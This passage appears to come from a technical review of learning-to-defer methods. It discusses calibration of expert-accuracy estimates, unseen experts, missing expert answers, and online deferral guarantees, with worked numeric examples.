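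With a small context set, a calibrated estimate can also be far from a new expert's true accuracy. The traffic-sign test had 50 context cases for 43 kinds of sign, or about one each. In the most varied population, each expert knew five signs perfectly and was right about 12 per cent of the time on the rest. If a new expert gets the single example of a sign right, and we ignore the other answers, there is a 52 per cent chance that the expert knows that sign perfectly. The correct estimate of the expert's accuracy on that sign is then 58 per cent. This estimate is calibrated across the population, but any one expert's accuracy on the sign is either 100 per cent or about 12 per cent.

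With no context set, the CIFAR-10 system kept nearly 99 per cent of cases, which Tailor and colleagues call a safe decision. Whether it is safe depends on how accurate the experts are. The paper describes them as highly diverse but also gives them a 95 per cent chance of being right outside their speciality, which would put them at the least diverse end of the scale. Highly diverse experts would be right on 27 per cent of cases on average, but the least diverse would be right on 96 per cent, and refusing to defer to them could cause avoidable errors.

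Later methods estimate the new expert's skill more explicitly. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) builds a Bayesian profile of each expert and reports relative gains of up to 28 per cent on unseen experts. The simplest such profile starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, so an expert who gets four answers out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 5/7, or 0.71. This estimate is calibrated only if the starting assumption fits the population the new expert comes from.

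In 2026 *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reported that earlier methods can perform poorly when new experts differ from those seen in training. It attributes this to deferral rules that depend on particular classes. For example, if every training expert who was good at melanomas was also good at moles, a network may rely on that pattern even when a new expert does not fit it. The proposed system therefore hides the class from the deferral rule and gives it only information such as the classifier's confidence in its top class and the expert's estimated skill on that class. This improved results for unseen experts on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, which includes answers from real people. The stated gains do not include calibration.

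*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training on particular experts. It bases deferral on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. That guarantee normally requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases, so it does not by itself extend to images from a new camera.

### Missing expert answers

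Experts rarely answer every training case. If the expert's correctness is learned as a separate yes-or-no problem, training can skip the unanswered cases, and the target is still the expert's true accuracy as long as answers are missing at random. Counting missing answers as incorrect would wrongly lower the target, for example from 0.6 to 0.3 for a dermatologist with half the answers missing.

Gaps in the expert's answers do more harm when they are not random. Suppose the dermatologist answers half the photographs of a certain kind and gets 80 per cent of them right, but would get only 40 per cent of the other half right. The dermatologist's true accuracy on that kind is 60 per cent, but the accuracy computed from the recorded answers is 80 per cent. Recalibrating on held-out records with the same gaps would still give 80 per cent.

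In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that trains a model of each expert to fill in missing answers. They removed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of each expert's answers at random. On CIFAR-100 they simulated two experts, each reliable on ten of the 20 broad categories and wrong half the time on the rest. They also used real annotators, including three for the Chaoyang medical images with accuracies of 87, 91 and 99 per cent. Overall, the method matched or beat earlier ones, but the comparison plots accuracy against coverage, which does not test the probabilities.

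A system that learns while in use creates the gaps through its own decisions. In the setting of Saketos and colleagues, the system must defer a question to learn whether the language model answered it correctly. Suppose the model is correct 60 per cent of the time at some confidence level, and deferring is worthwhile when accuracy is below 80 per cent. The chance that the first three answers the experts check are all correct is 22 per cent. If that happens, the observed accuracy is 100 per cent, and a system that relies on it stops deferring and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

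Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate, which rises as evidence accumulates. For a run of 50,000 questions, three right answers out of three give an estimate of about 1 per cent, and it takes 60 right answers in a row to pass 80 per cent. This estimate is not calibrated and is not meant to be. Their tests on mathematical and medical questions measure the extra loss incurred while learning, not calibration.

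*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers the reverse problem when predicting numbers instead of classes. The system observes its own errors in every round but observes an expert's answer only after paying for it. If it underestimates an expert, the estimate can stay too low because the system never buys the answers that would raise it.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* gives a guarantee for classification when both the cases and the available experts change over time. The total excess loss over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average excess per case shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3). At that rate, cutting the average tenfold can take 1,000 times as many cases. The guarantee limits the loss from wrong decisions but does not ensure that the probabilities behind them are calibrated.
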